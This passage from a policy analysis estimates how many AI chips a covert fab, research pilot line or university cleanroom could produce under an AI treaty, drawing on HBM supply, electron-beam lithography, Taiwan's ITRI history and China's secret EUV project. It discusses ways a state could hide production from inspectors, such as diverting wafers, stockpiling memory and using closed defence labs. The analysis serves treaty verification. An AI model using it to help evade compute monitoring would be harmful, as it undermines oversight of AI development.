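Ascend-type chips would need even more HBM. The version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM has room for four stacks. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, a middling rate, the secret pilot line would make 250,000 chips a year, which would need a million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers can supply Huawei, the country's largest AI chip company, with enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026, slightly fewer than the pilot line would make.

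Buyers outside China would also struggle to find spare memory. IFP, an American think tank, reports that TSMC and the main HBM suppliers had far more orders than they could fill in 2026, and that some customers offered double the usual price. If a supplier secretly sent a million stacks elsewhere, its customers would probably notice.

The limited supply of HBM rules out the largest numbers in the table but does little to prevent the smaller ones. In the poor case, the 11,000 large processors would need only 55,000 stacks, less than 3 per cent of CXMT's expected output. Theft, false scrap reports or a few smuggled shipments might supply that many.

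A government could also buy memory before an agreement took effect. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024, with full compliance required by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and China's total purchases came to 13 million. Negotiations over an AI treaty would last much longer than a month, so a state that intended to cheat would have plenty of time to stock up. To cover such stockpiles, the treaty would have to require governments to declare existing memory as well as existing processors.

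The designers could also do without HBM. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million. About a third of these would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, but half would be a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses cheaper, slower memory similar to that in phones. This version has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM. Patel and colleagues doubt that chips with such memory suit leading language models, and Huawei sells this version for reading users' prompts, the part of a model's work that depends least on memory speed. A secret project would lose performance by using such memory, but its chips would contain no HBM for inspectors to count.

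Packaging also requires wafers for the interposers. An interposer large enough for one H100-sized die and its memory might cover 1,700 mm², so about 25 would fit on a wafer. The operator would need about 11,000 interposer wafers for 280,000 chips, more than the line starts in a year for the processors. Interposers have fairly coarse wiring, so another, older fab could make them, but its involvement would also have to be kept secret.

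Some packages also fail after the processor and memory are in place, which wastes both of these expensive parts. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Huawei's packages succeeded in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 280,000 good processors would yield 224,000 chips.

How easily a pilot line could get its chips packaged depends on the country. A line in Europe or the United States would have few options besides TSMC. China has a large packaging industry, with firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and Epoch AI regards packaging as one of China's strengths. For a secret Chinese project, memory would be much scarcer than packaging.

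### Whether the output would be small

A pilot line's yearly output would certainly be small compared with the world's stock of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten used a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which is already out of date. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the large data centres Epoch AI tracks had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27 per cent of all deployed AI computing power. That implies a total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, but this estimate is rough because the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction.

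Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a stock of about 22 million AI chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce another 23 million in 2026. With chips from Google, Amazon and AMD included, the world may well have more than 50 million by the end of 2026.

The best case in the table, 280,000 chips, is about 0.6 per cent of 44 million. Nvidia produces that much computing power in four or five days. The share would shrink further if the industry kept growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. But an agreement that capped chip production would end that growth, and a secret line's share of new chips would stop falling.

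The 125,000 H100-equivalents in the table's second row would add a seventh to the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The site would have less than 2 per cent of the advanced-node wafer capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have. Its output would help a government whose AI developers cannot get enough chips, but it would not be enough to support a leading AI company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the smallest of five leading American developers, SpaceXAI, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, and the largest, OpenAI, used about 1.7 million.

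In *AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to put AI chips under joint control. One branch assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. These are existing chips that a government hides when the agreement begins, rather than chips made in a secret fab. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the forecasters think inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and place auditors in the factories that make new ones. They calculate that a covert project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* adds that the forecasters remain substantially uncertain about covert projects and disagreed about them while writing.

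A pilot line with an excellent yield could make 500,000 H100-equivalents in a little under two years, if it had enough memory. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre and with Huawei's smaller dies, it would take four years, and at 0.5 flaws about ten. A pilot line is therefore a slow way to supply a large covert project, and a government has quicker ways, such as smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is more than a pilot line would make in the table's best year, and smuggling doesn't require running a fab. But once borders and factories are under watch, a government would need a secret line to add to a hidden stock of old chips or replace those that fail.

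In a year, a pilot line could make enough chips to fill a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. With H100-sized dies, it would pass that number even at 0.5 defects per square centimetre. With 400 mm² dies, it would do so at any density below about 0.9 defects per square centimetre. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a government is actively hiding its data centres, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Smaller sites are harder still to spot, since one with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

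The operator also would not need the whole line. At 40 wafers a month, the institute in the earlier example would divert 480 a year. At 0.26 flaws, these would yield Huawei-type chips equivalent to about 6,000 H100s. That is below the satellite limit but far above the 16 H100s at which the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues starts to require monitoring. By the draft's arithmetic, 1,600 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about a week, and the institute could make the equivalent in a little over three months. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power. The number of chips needed for a violation is therefore likely to fall.

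## What university cleanrooms can and cannot make

University cleanrooms far outnumber pilot lines. NNCI (2026), the American network of shared facilities whose Stanford guide appears above, lists 71 facilities at its 16 sites, with more than 2,200 tools. Some of the facilities are microscopy centres or other laboratories without a cleanroom. Inspectors could not watch every university cleanroom closely, so it matters how much any of them could make. Many can draw finer lines than a production fab prints, but only over small areas and usually without the rest of a modern process.

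### Cornell, MIT and Tsinghua

Cornell University has an electron-beam writer that accepts anything from a 5 mm fragment to a 300 mm wafer and draws features of 6 nm, according to NNCI's *JEOL 9500*. For comparison, High-NA EUV machines have a resolution of 8 nm, according to LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*. Cornell's best machine for printing with light is a much older design that works at 248 nm, a wavelength factories used for nodes of roughly 250 to 130 nm. Cornell NanoScale Facility (2024) calls it the only deep ultraviolet stepper in the network. If so, none of the network's sites then had a machine like those SMIC uses to print its 7 nm chips.

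Cornell had 1,150 users in the year to September 2025. Almost a third of them worked in the life sciences and only an eighth in electronics.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a larger facility, MIT.nano. More than 1,500 researchers a year share its over 200 tools, and MIT News' *Powering 160,000 hours of discovery at MIT.nano* reports 88,000 tool uses a year. MIT's two electron-beam writers take wafers of up to 200 mm and draw features below 30 nm, according to MIT.nano's *Elionix HS-50*. Researchers reserve tools through a central system that also handles their training and bills. MIT.nano asks for four to six hours of training on one of the electron-beam writers, after which users book and run it themselves.

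If a process had 500 steps and each use treated one wafer, those 88,000 uses, a year of work by everyone at MIT.nano, would finish 176 wafers, a small output for a factory. Some machines can treat several wafers at once, but many of the other tools are microscopes and measuring instruments, which don't fabricate anything.

The shared cleanroom at Tsinghua University in Beijing covers about 1,200 m² and serves users day and night. According to the university's *Center of Nanofabrication* (2023), the centre has an electron-beam writer that draws 10 nm lines, and it can process, test and package 4-inch (100 mm) wafers. Some of its tools take 8-inch wafers. A 100 mm wafer has room for only four or five dies the size of the H100's processor.

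All three sites have plenty of tools, but they are even further than a pilot line from having a chipmaking process. An electron-beam writer that accepts 300 mm wafers is of little help if the furnaces and etching machines do not. Users also bring many different materials, which leave traces in the machines. Alignment is another problem. Southampton Nanofabrication Centre's *Electron Beam Lithography* gives an accuracy of about 10 nm for aligning one layer with another on the centre's very fine writer, an error several times larger than a 7 nm process allows.

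### Why electron beams are slow

In electron-beam lithography, the user coats a wafer with a resist that reacts to electrons. The machine steers a narrow beam across it and switches the beam on only where the pattern requires. The user then develops the resist and etches the wafer as in ordinary lithography. Because there is no reticle to make, researchers can change a design and write it the same day. But the beam has to draw every shape on every die, whereas a scanner prints a large area in one exposure.

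The writing time depends on how much electric charge the resist needs. If D is the dose (charge per unit of area), A the area of the wafer, c the share of it that the beam has to expose and I the beam current, then:

t = DAc / I

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². Suppose the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, an electron beam has to expose 30 per cent of the wafer, and the beam current is 10 nanoamperes. The beam then has to deliver about 21,000 microcoulombs, which takes 2.1 million seconds, or about 25 days.

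The 25 days cover one layer on one wafer, with the machine running day and night and no time allowed for moving the wafer or calibrating the beam. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015) gives the speed needed for volume production as more than 100 wafers an hour. At 100 an hour, a scanner would print 60,000 wafers in that time.

Real jobs can take much longer. MIT.nano tells its users that exposing half of a square 0.5 mm on each side takes about 3.5 minutes at 10 nanoamperes in PMMA, a common resist that needs a lot of charge. This implies a dose about 17 times the one assumed here, and at that rate the wafer would take more than a year. Users can choose a more sensitive resist or a stronger beam, but both reduce resolution, according to *Advanced scanning probe lithography*.

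The electronics also limit the speed. Cornell's writer and one of MIT's can address at most 100 million points a second. With points 10 nm apart, the exposed part of the wafer contains about 210 trillion of them, so the layer would take 25 days however strong the beam was. With points 5 nm apart, it would take about 100 days.

Writing a single die takes much less time. On the original assumptions, an H100-sized die needs just under seven hours per layer, so a machine could write 20 layers in less than six days, which is tolerable for a prototype. Sixteen such dies would take three months of continuous writing, and 1,600 dies, enough for the week-long forbidden training run described earlier, would take 25 years. Both figures assume that every die works and that the university can carry out the rest of an advanced process.

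### Machines with many beams

Engineers have tried to solve the speed problem by writing with many beams at once. Mapper, a Dutch company, designed a machine with 65,000 beams to pattern one 300 mm wafer an hour for the 28 nm node, and installed a prototype at CEA-Leti in France. In one test the prototype exposed 100 squares, each 5 mm across, in under an hour, covering a total of 25 cm², less than 4 per cent of the wafer.

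Mapper went bankrupt in late 2018, during what Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits* describes as a shakeout among makers of multi-beam machines. Technical obstacles partly caused the shakeout. ASML then agreed to buy Mapper's intellectual property (ASML, 2019).

One obstacle is the amount of pattern data that has to reach the electron beams, a difficulty that *Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography* (2015) points to. With points 10 nm apart and one bit for each, a single layer on a 300 mm wafer takes about 88 terabytes before compression. A machine that writes a wafer an hour has to send all of that data to the beams in that time.

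The Californian company Multibeam launched a more modest machine in July 2026. According to LaPedus, it has about 18 small columns with one beam each, resolves 30 nm and is ten times as productive as a single-beam writer. If that ratio holds for the worked example, a layer would take two and a half days. The table assumes 20 layers per wafer and a machine that runs nonstop.

| Machine | Time for one layer | Wafers a year |
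|---|---|---|
| Single beam at 10 nanoamperes | 25 days | fewer than 1 |
| Multibeam's machine, at ten times that speed | 2.5 days | 7 |
| Mapper's design speed | 1 hour | 440 |
| Scanner at 100 wafers an hour | 36 seconds | 44,000 |

Even Mapper's 440 wafers would have been at a node several generations behind today's AI processors. Multibeam is aiming its machine at work such as advanced packaging and quantum devices, not at leading-edge processors or memory. National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered one for delivery in 2027, and its planned uses include interposers, according to Photonics Online's *Multibeam Secures First Taiwan Order For Newly Launched MBX Platform*. A university with such a machine could therefore help package AI chips before it could make their processors. Seven wafers a year would yield few interposers, though their coarser wiring would probably be faster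 to write.

Multi-beam writing has succeeded commercially in making reticles, which the industry usually calls masks. IMS Nanofabrication's *Our products* lists a machine with 262,144 beams that writes a mask in under ten hours. The company's latest design has 590,000 beams, and Technikum Wien (2026) names Intel, Samsung and TSMC among the manufacturers that depend on such machines. The pattern on a mask covers about 130 cm². At ten hours a mask, writing each layer of a 300 mm wafer at the same speed would take more than two days. Mask makers can accept this speed because a fab prints thousands of wafers from one mask.

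### The Zhejiang University machine

In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented an electron-beam writer named Xizhi. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) describes it as a tool for research on quantum chips, with an accuracy of 0.6 nm and a line width of 8 nm. The university had already put it on sale, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025), and TrendForce's *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (2025) reports that a client had tested it.

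CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* considers Xizhi suitable for research, prototypes and mask production, but not for the volumes that advanced AI needs, because its beam writes point by point. The paper therefore rejects the claim in some Chinese media that the machine offers a way around export controls and ASML's near-monopoly. It also argues that Chinese universities and local governments have reasons to exaggerate their progress, since good news attracts recognition and money. The arithmetic above supports CSIS on volume. Published descriptions of Xizhi give a line width of 8 nm but not the number of wafers it can process an hour.

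CSIS still calls the machine a real advance for Chinese research, because export controls had kept such tools from leading institutes. Some universities did have comparable ones. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists an electron-beam writer that draws lines of 8 nm or less. The bigger change may be that foreigners can see less, because a Chinese institute that buys a Chinese machine leaves no export licence or customs record abroad.

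There seems to have been no public news of Xizhi in 2026. Since CSIS wrote, however, a state-backed company in Shanghai has started series production of immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Those machines are going to production fabs and matter far more than Xizhi for the number of AI chips China can make.

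### What a university could give a hidden fab

A university could more plausibly supply a secret factory than serve as one, and the most obvious thing it could supply is trained people. NNCI's sites trained 5,163 new users in a year, so the 60 technicians in the earlier hypothetical case would be little more than one per cent of that number. But most new users probably learn only a little. NNCI's users, including experienced ones, averaged 79 hours in the facilities that year, and many work in fields such as biology or materials. Learning to operate an etching machine does not teach someone to keep hundreds of steps stable. The permanent staff know more, but there are few of them. Tsinghua's centre has just over 30 technical professionals.

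Universities also produce process knowledge. A group can work out how to etch a new material on a small wafer, and a factory can start from that recipe, although its engineers must retune it for larger wafers and different machines. Tsinghua's centre also offers chip design software, and its users have built experimental chips that compute inside their memory. A university can do all of this without making chips in large numbers, and honest engineering departments do nearly all of it too.

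Purchases are harder to judge. Cornell listed about 20 pieces of equipment it had installed or expected between January 2024 and April 2025, including machines for depositing films, etching, electroplating, grinding wafers and bonding them temporarily. These were ordinary purchases for an open facility, but a university that meant to pass some of the machines on would have much the same list. Wafer size offers some protection, because a machine built for 100 mm wafers is no use on a 300 mm line, and a campus that bought many 300 mm machines without such a line would stand out. Purchases of chemicals, spare parts and measuring instruments reveal less.

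Masks might be the most valuable product a university's electron-beam writer could make for a hidden fab, because each mask can be used to print many wafers. Under the worked example's assumptions, one mask would take about four and a half days. But an advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and any flaw in a mask can reappear on every die the fab prints with it, so the maker also needs specialised inspection and repair machines. A university could more easily supply masks for an older process, or a few replacements, than a full set for a 7 nm processor.

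### Secrecy on an open campus

Large-scale work would be hard to hide in an ordinary university cleanroom because outsiders use it too. A quarter of users at NNCI, the American network, come from outside the host institutions, and at Tsinghua the share is about 31 per cent. Over ten years, people from 240 foreign institutions in 55 countries used NNCI. It had only 44 visitors from foreign institutions in the latest year, but that figure excludes foreign students enrolled at the host universities, whom NNCI counts as local.

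A secret project would also take machine time from other users, who would complain. Peking University opens its electron-beam writer to users for 800 hours a year and charges outsiders 2,500 yuan an hour. One layer of the 300 mm wafer would take about 590 of those hours.

A shared facility's booking system records who used which machine and for how long, so months of identical runs would leave a pattern. Researchers also want to publish, and users of Cornell's facility produced at least 195 papers in 2024. MIT's booking system includes a publications database where users can see who else works with the same tools, according to MIT.nano's *NEMO Quick Start* (2024). Students graduate and staff change jobs. In early 2024, one Cornell staff member moved to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, and another returned after ten years away.

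This openness has gaps. NNCI leaves 139 companies off its list of users because their contracts keep them anonymous, and it notes that industrial users seldom publish. A student at the next machine may not know what a company's sample is for. Such confidential work could hide a few wafers or one process step much more easily than a production run.

A closed defence laboratory on a campus lacks most of these safeguards. It can admit only citizens with security clearance, keep its booking records secret and forbid publication, and its staff may not be free to discuss their work after they leave. If its only tool for fine features is a single-beam writer, it will still be too slow to make chips in large numbers. With immersion scanners and a full set of other machines, it would be a pilot line, and the output figures for pilot lines would apply to it. An agreement that exempted all universities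 would also exempt this laboratory.

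## Research institutes that have produced chips

Taiwan's two main contract chipmakers, TSMC and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), grew out of a government research institute. Several American laboratories have made chips for the government for decades without growing into contract chipmakers. Both histories are relevant to how fast a research site can become a producer and how much of that change outsiders could see.

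### Taiwan's demonstration line

The Taiwanese government created the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 and soon gave it the job of starting a chip industry. ITRI bought its process from RCA, an American electronics company. The process made features of about 7 micrometres, roughly a thousand times coarser than a 7 nm label suggests. The National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute* calls the technology obsolete but adds that RCA had already tested and proved it, which suited beginners.

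Ding-Hua Hu, the project's director, described the deal in an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012). The two sides signed on 5 March 1976. The government had budgeted about $12 million over four years, and roughly $3 million went to RCA. RCA trained 37 engineers, some for a year, and left them to run night shifts at its factory alone. Ding-Yuan Yang, who led the group in America, told the Computer History Museum that he had the engineers write down everything they saw, even the tissue for wiping the floor, because RCA's staff did not always know which details mattered.

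ITRI's line made its first chips in 1977. RCA had guaranteed a yield of 17 per cent, and ITRI reached 70 to 80 per cent. Robert Tsao, an ITRI engineer who later ran UMC, told the Computer History Museum that ITRI beat the guarantee because the machines were new and the target was low. The products included chips for electronic watches and musical greeting cards, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s* (2024). This also helped, because small chips are less likely to contain a flaw. If a watch chip measured 10 mm², a yield of 75 per cent would mean almost three flaws per square centimetre. At that density, about one in 100,000 of Huawei's 400 mm² AI dies would work.

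The agreed output was 500 wafers a week, which Hu thought was enough for experiments but not for learning to manufacture. The line he built made 4,000 a week. These were three-inch wafers, each with about a fifteenth of the area of a 300 mm wafer, so a year's output had the area of about 13,000 modern wafers. ITRI's line therefore processed a larger area of silicon than Albany's published maximum, although its wafers went through far fewer steps.

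Hu gave his figure more than 30 years later, and the other figures match it only loosely. Tsao put the line's capacity at about 20,000 wafers but didn't say over what period. If he meant a month, the two men roughly agree. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance* gives an output of just over a million chips a year by 1978. At 200 good chips a wafer, that would take only about 100 wafers a week, so the line probably reached 4,000 a week some time later.

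Officials had approved a "shop", which processes small batches, but Hu was running a "plant", which makes things in quantity. They let him call it a factory only after it had shown good results and low costs. This is the closest documented parallel to a production fab registered as research, though the government wanted a chip industry and had no inspectors to deceive. Hu had picked a plot on the edge of ITRI's grounds, with room to expand, so that the whole site could later become a company.

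The clearest signs of production at ITRI were commercial. The line had to sell chips to pay for its next batch of materials, and for a while its staff took a 20 per cent pay cut. Yang recalled that no Taiwanese company wanted watch chips from a research institute, so the first chips went to a Hong Kong watchmaker who had been at university with one of the engineers. ITRI ended up training accountants and sales staff, which Yang thought a bit strange for a research institute.

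Taiwan's government had trouble overseeing the work. RCA would guarantee its yields only if ITRI bought the same machines as RCA, but Taiwanese law required open bidding. Tsao got around this by buying named brands through a state trading office in New York, and investigators then pursued him for almost a year. When the engineers had to send a chip design abroad on magnetic tape for mask-making, the military authorities blocked it because they couldn't understand the contents. They eventually assigned the team an inspector who, according to Tsao, understood none of the work.

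### UMC and TSMC

Hu could not turn the line into a company as planned, because the law barred the government from transferring the land, building or machines. The government instead founded UMC in 1980, with a 44 per cent stake, and ITRI helped design and build a new plant for it. The old line ran three-inch wafers and could move up to four-inch ones, while UMC's plant could move from four-inch to six-inch wafers.

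UMC began production in April 1982, six years after the RCA contract. *Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983* (Wang, 2003) counts three years for moving the process from RCA to ITRI and three more for moving it from ITRI to UMC. The second move took as long as the first even though ITRI and UMC were both in Hsinchu and 31 ITRI staff went with the process.

Accounts differ on what happened to the original line. Asterisk reports that ITRI gave it to UMC, and the National Academies say that UMC took much of the electronics centre's equipment. Hu and Tsao, who were there, say that the plant stayed with ITRI. Tsao had reason to remember, since the plant competed with UMC for customers, and Yang mentions many conflicts between the two. ITRI thus kept producing chips after helping to start UMC, and an inspector would have been wrong to assume that manufacturing had moved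 out with the new company.

ITRI built a working factory for TSMC before the company existed. By Tsao's account, the institute spent five years and $100 million on the plant, its second, which was for six-inch wafers. The new company leased it in 1987. The National Academies count 130 ITRI staff who moved to TSMC, while Tsao speaks of 500 to 600 trainees and complains that TSMC got what amounted to a free factory. Tsao was running TSMC's main rival at the time, so the National Academies' lower staff figure is probably safer.

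That factory was small, with a first-year capacity of 6,615 six-inch wafers, according to TSMC. TSMC grew by opening a second fab of its own, and before a third one opened it was making more than a million six-inch wafers a year, about 150 times its initial capacity. This growth also took more money than a research budget would have covered. Investors had put in $282 million by the end of 1988, according to TechInsights. UMC now runs 12 fabs.

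The table converts these figures into 300 mm wafers by area but does not adjust for the number of steps, which has grown greatly since the 1970s.

| Line | Stated wafers | 300 mm equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|
| ITRI line, as agreed | 500 three-inch a week | 1,700 |
| ITRI line, as Hu ran it | 4,000 three-inch a week | 13,000 |
| TSMC, first year | 6,615 six-inch a year | 1,700 |
| Albany, published maximum | 10,000 full-flow a year | 10,000 |
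| UMC, today | 400,000 a month (300 mm equivalent) | 4.8 million |

ITRI continued to move staff into industry for years. About 200 people, mostly from the demonstration line, went to the memory maker Winbond, founded in 1987. ITRI later spun off its mask-making department as a company, and in 1994 another 310 people left for the chipmaker Vanguard. By one estimate that the National Academies cite, 13,000 ITRI staff had gone into industry by 2008. These teams moved openly to known commercial companies, but their size suggests that an institute may need to send only a few dozen to a few hundred people to form the core team of a hidden fab, provided they have already run a line together.

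Yang considered a factory inside a research institute unique and did not expect to see another, but he was thinking of commercial factories. Several American laboratories have long had similar facilities, with the government as the customer.

### Laboratories that make chips for the state

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, has made its own chips since the 1970s. Weapons electronics have to survive intense radiation, and few commercial chipmakers want such small orders. Sandia lists a 350 nm process for radiation-hardened chips and more than 30,000 deliveries of them. Its broader count of about 300,000 parts across 44 products includes diodes, sensors and small circuits made from other semiconductors. Only 13 of those products were silicon chips from the 350 nm process.

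More than 650 people work at Sandia's MESA complex. As of 2015, it received about $50 million a year in basic funding, and individual weapons programmes paid for extra staff and materials, according to *MESA complex starts largest production series* (2015). An AI company would get very few chips for that money, but Sandia was paying for parts that it could trust and could obtain nowhere else.

Sandia National Laboratories does research and production in the same place. *Sandia's Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities* describes dozens of products moving through the complex alongside research programmes, so an inspector who found a finished product there would not have found anything improper. A foreign inspector might not get to see the products, because the work falls under American arms-export rules, which restrict what foreigners may see. An AI chip agreement would have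 to settle what inspectors could check at such a site, and other countries would object as well as the United States.

Sandia National Laboratories' move from six-inch to eight-inch wafers suggests how long it takes to re-establish even an old process. In 2015 managers had $150 million over seven years for new tools and hoped to finish by about 2020. Staff then had to adjust hundreds of interrelated settings so that chips from the new machines would match those from the old ones. Sandia's *National security chip plant gets an upgrade* gave 2021 as the expected end. Sandia was moving its own process, in its own building, with people who had run it for years. Sandia Lab News reports six years of planning to keep weapons production going during the change. Speed was not the priority, so a government in a hurry could probably finish sooner, but it would still have to adjust the settings.

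Sandia National Laboratories has needed new facilities just to keep making chips at low volume. Its timeline shows a first fab in 1976, another in 1988, new silicon tools in 2005 and a further foundry planned for 2027. New construction at a research site is therefore weak evidence that its output is growing.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the defence research centre near Boston, has its own fab. The centre's *Microelectronics Laboratory* describes production-class tools for 200 mm wafers in about 18,000 square feet of cleanroom. The tools serve the centre's own programmes, including work on very sensitive light detectors.

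The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, put a fab at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) dates the fab's launch to 1990. The NSA says it built the fab because commercial suppliers had difficulty meeting its needs and some of the chips were highly classified. The fab made chips in small lots, with features smaller than a micrometre. Rhea's *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* reports that the plant cost more than $200 million and that National Semiconductor, a commercial chip company, ran it.

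Rhea's article came about because the agency had begun looking for more customers for what its officials called a "fast-turnaround, low-volume niche business". A fab costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, which led one of the world's most secretive organisations to advertise, just as it had led ITRI to Hong Kong. The plant closed anyway because, according to the trade publication I-Connect007, upgrading it every few years became too expensive.

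A government that wanted no customers would have had less reason to talk about its chip production. Historians and journalists can document only the cases whose owners eventually spoke about them, so the most secretive cases are probably missing from the public record.

IBM has its Loon and Nighthawk quantum processors made on 300 mm wafers at Albany, and it plans to have every later chip on its quantum roadmap made the same way, according to NY Creates' *Accelerating Innovation* (2025). Quantum computers need few processors, so a research line can supply a whole product family. IBM and the Commerce Department are also planning a separate company and a secure fab for the same campus, which would repeat the Taiwanese sequence of a research line followed by a dedicated factory.

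### What a small producer would have to build

In these cases, institutes made small numbers of specialised chips for years, and high-volume production came with new buildings, new machines and a company to run them. None of the chips was an AI processor, and none of the institutes was trying to fool foreign inspectors, so a state that wanted 20,000 AI chips for a forbidden project would be in a different position from UMC or TSMC.

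It would not need a new building just to handle the volume. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, the mid-range rate used earlier, a 300 mm wafer yields about 25 of Huawei's two-die chips, so 20,000 chips take 800 wafers. At 0.5 flaws per square centimetre, they take about 2,000. Both totals are within the number of wafers Albany says it can start in three months, and 2,000 wafers is not much more silicon by area than TSMC's leased factory could process in its first year. Memory and packaging would still have to come from elsewhere.

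The state would not need a company either. Hu needed one because of a property law, and UMC and TSMC needed investors and had to match their competitors' prices. A government that makes chips for itself can pay for them out of a defence budget and keep a process running long after commercial chipmakers have dropped it, as Sandia did at 350 nm. Even defence budgets run out, as the NSA's plant showed, but that plant's chips had to keep pace with an industry that improved every few years. Under an agreement that froze AI chip development, a covert producer might have much less progress to match.

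Getting the process would be much harder. ITRI had a willing teacher, a process whose faults had already been fixed and products that tolerated dirt, and it still took more than a year to make its first chips. None of these institutes developed a leading-edge process alone and then made large processors on it in quantity. The most likely secret producer is therefore an institute whose government also controls a foundry with a working process at about 7 nm. China has such a foundry, and state institutes that already make military chips. Even there, transferring the process would probably take closer to the three years Wang gives for the move from ITRI to UMC than the few months one might expect from simply copying recipes. A 7 nm process is also far more complicated than the one ITRI handed over.

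Outsiders would have much less to notice than they did when ITRI expanded production in Taiwan. To grow from 500 wafers a week to 4,000, ITRI had to buy eight times as many blank wafers, find customers and hire people to deal with them. An institute that already starts 10,000 wafers a year could set aside 800 for AI processors without buying any more, and it would not need customers because it would not be selling the processors.

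## Secret and restricted chip research in China

The best-documented secret chip research project is in China, where engineers built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The laboratory had made no chips when the project became public, so the case is more relevant to how research sites could help a hidden fab than to how research lines could make chips themselves.

### The Shenzhen prototype

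Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies mainly on two anonymous people who knew of it. They said a team of former ASML engineers finished the machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's design. It takes up nearly a whole factory floor. The team failed to match the size of ASML's most advanced EUV machines, which are about as big as a school bus, and made its own version many times larger to get more power.

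An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, and mirrors focus the light it emits. By December 2025 the Shenzhen machine could produce this light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics. ASML's mirrors come from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and the project had struggled to get comparable ones.

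The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its machines didn't produce commercially available chips until 2019. The Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the technology works, and many of them used to build it. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that success was only a matter of time. He said the prototype would be meaningful progress if its light source was powerful and reliable enough and caused little contamination.

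The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the participating companies and state institutes, which have thousands of engineers working on it. Two of the institutes belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to one of Reuters' sources, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics worked out how to bring the EUV light into the machine's optical system, which allowed the prototype to start operating.

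The role of the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics is less clear. Lin Nan, who once headed light source technology at ASML, leads a team there that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters counts Lin among the recruits to China's effort but doesn't say which of the team's inventions, if any, went into the Shenzhen machine.

The authorities classified the work as a matter of national security. Some recruits used false names, even with former colleagues who recognised them. Huawei kept its chip teams apart so that each knew little about the others' work, and many team members slept on site during the working week.

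The project got many of its parts by dismantling old ASML machines or buying second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that concealed the final buyer. It also used export-restricted Japanese components. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts of lithography machines while a camera over each desk recorded the process.

### How the secret came out

The prototype became public less than a year after it was completed, about six years into the project, because people who knew about the work talked to reporters. Foreign governments have not said when they first learned of the project. Leaks were always a risk because it involved thousands of engineers and recruited abroad. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching people like them since at least 2020.

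Some traces of the work were already public. In March 2025 the Changchun institute advertised on its website for lithography researchers with doctorates, offering "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan (about $560,000). The Shanghai team had filed patents. Auctioneers in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as late as October 2025. None of this would have proved that a secret machine existed, because optics institutes hire such researchers and file such patents anyway. EUV light sources also have other uses, such as inspecting masks and wafers.

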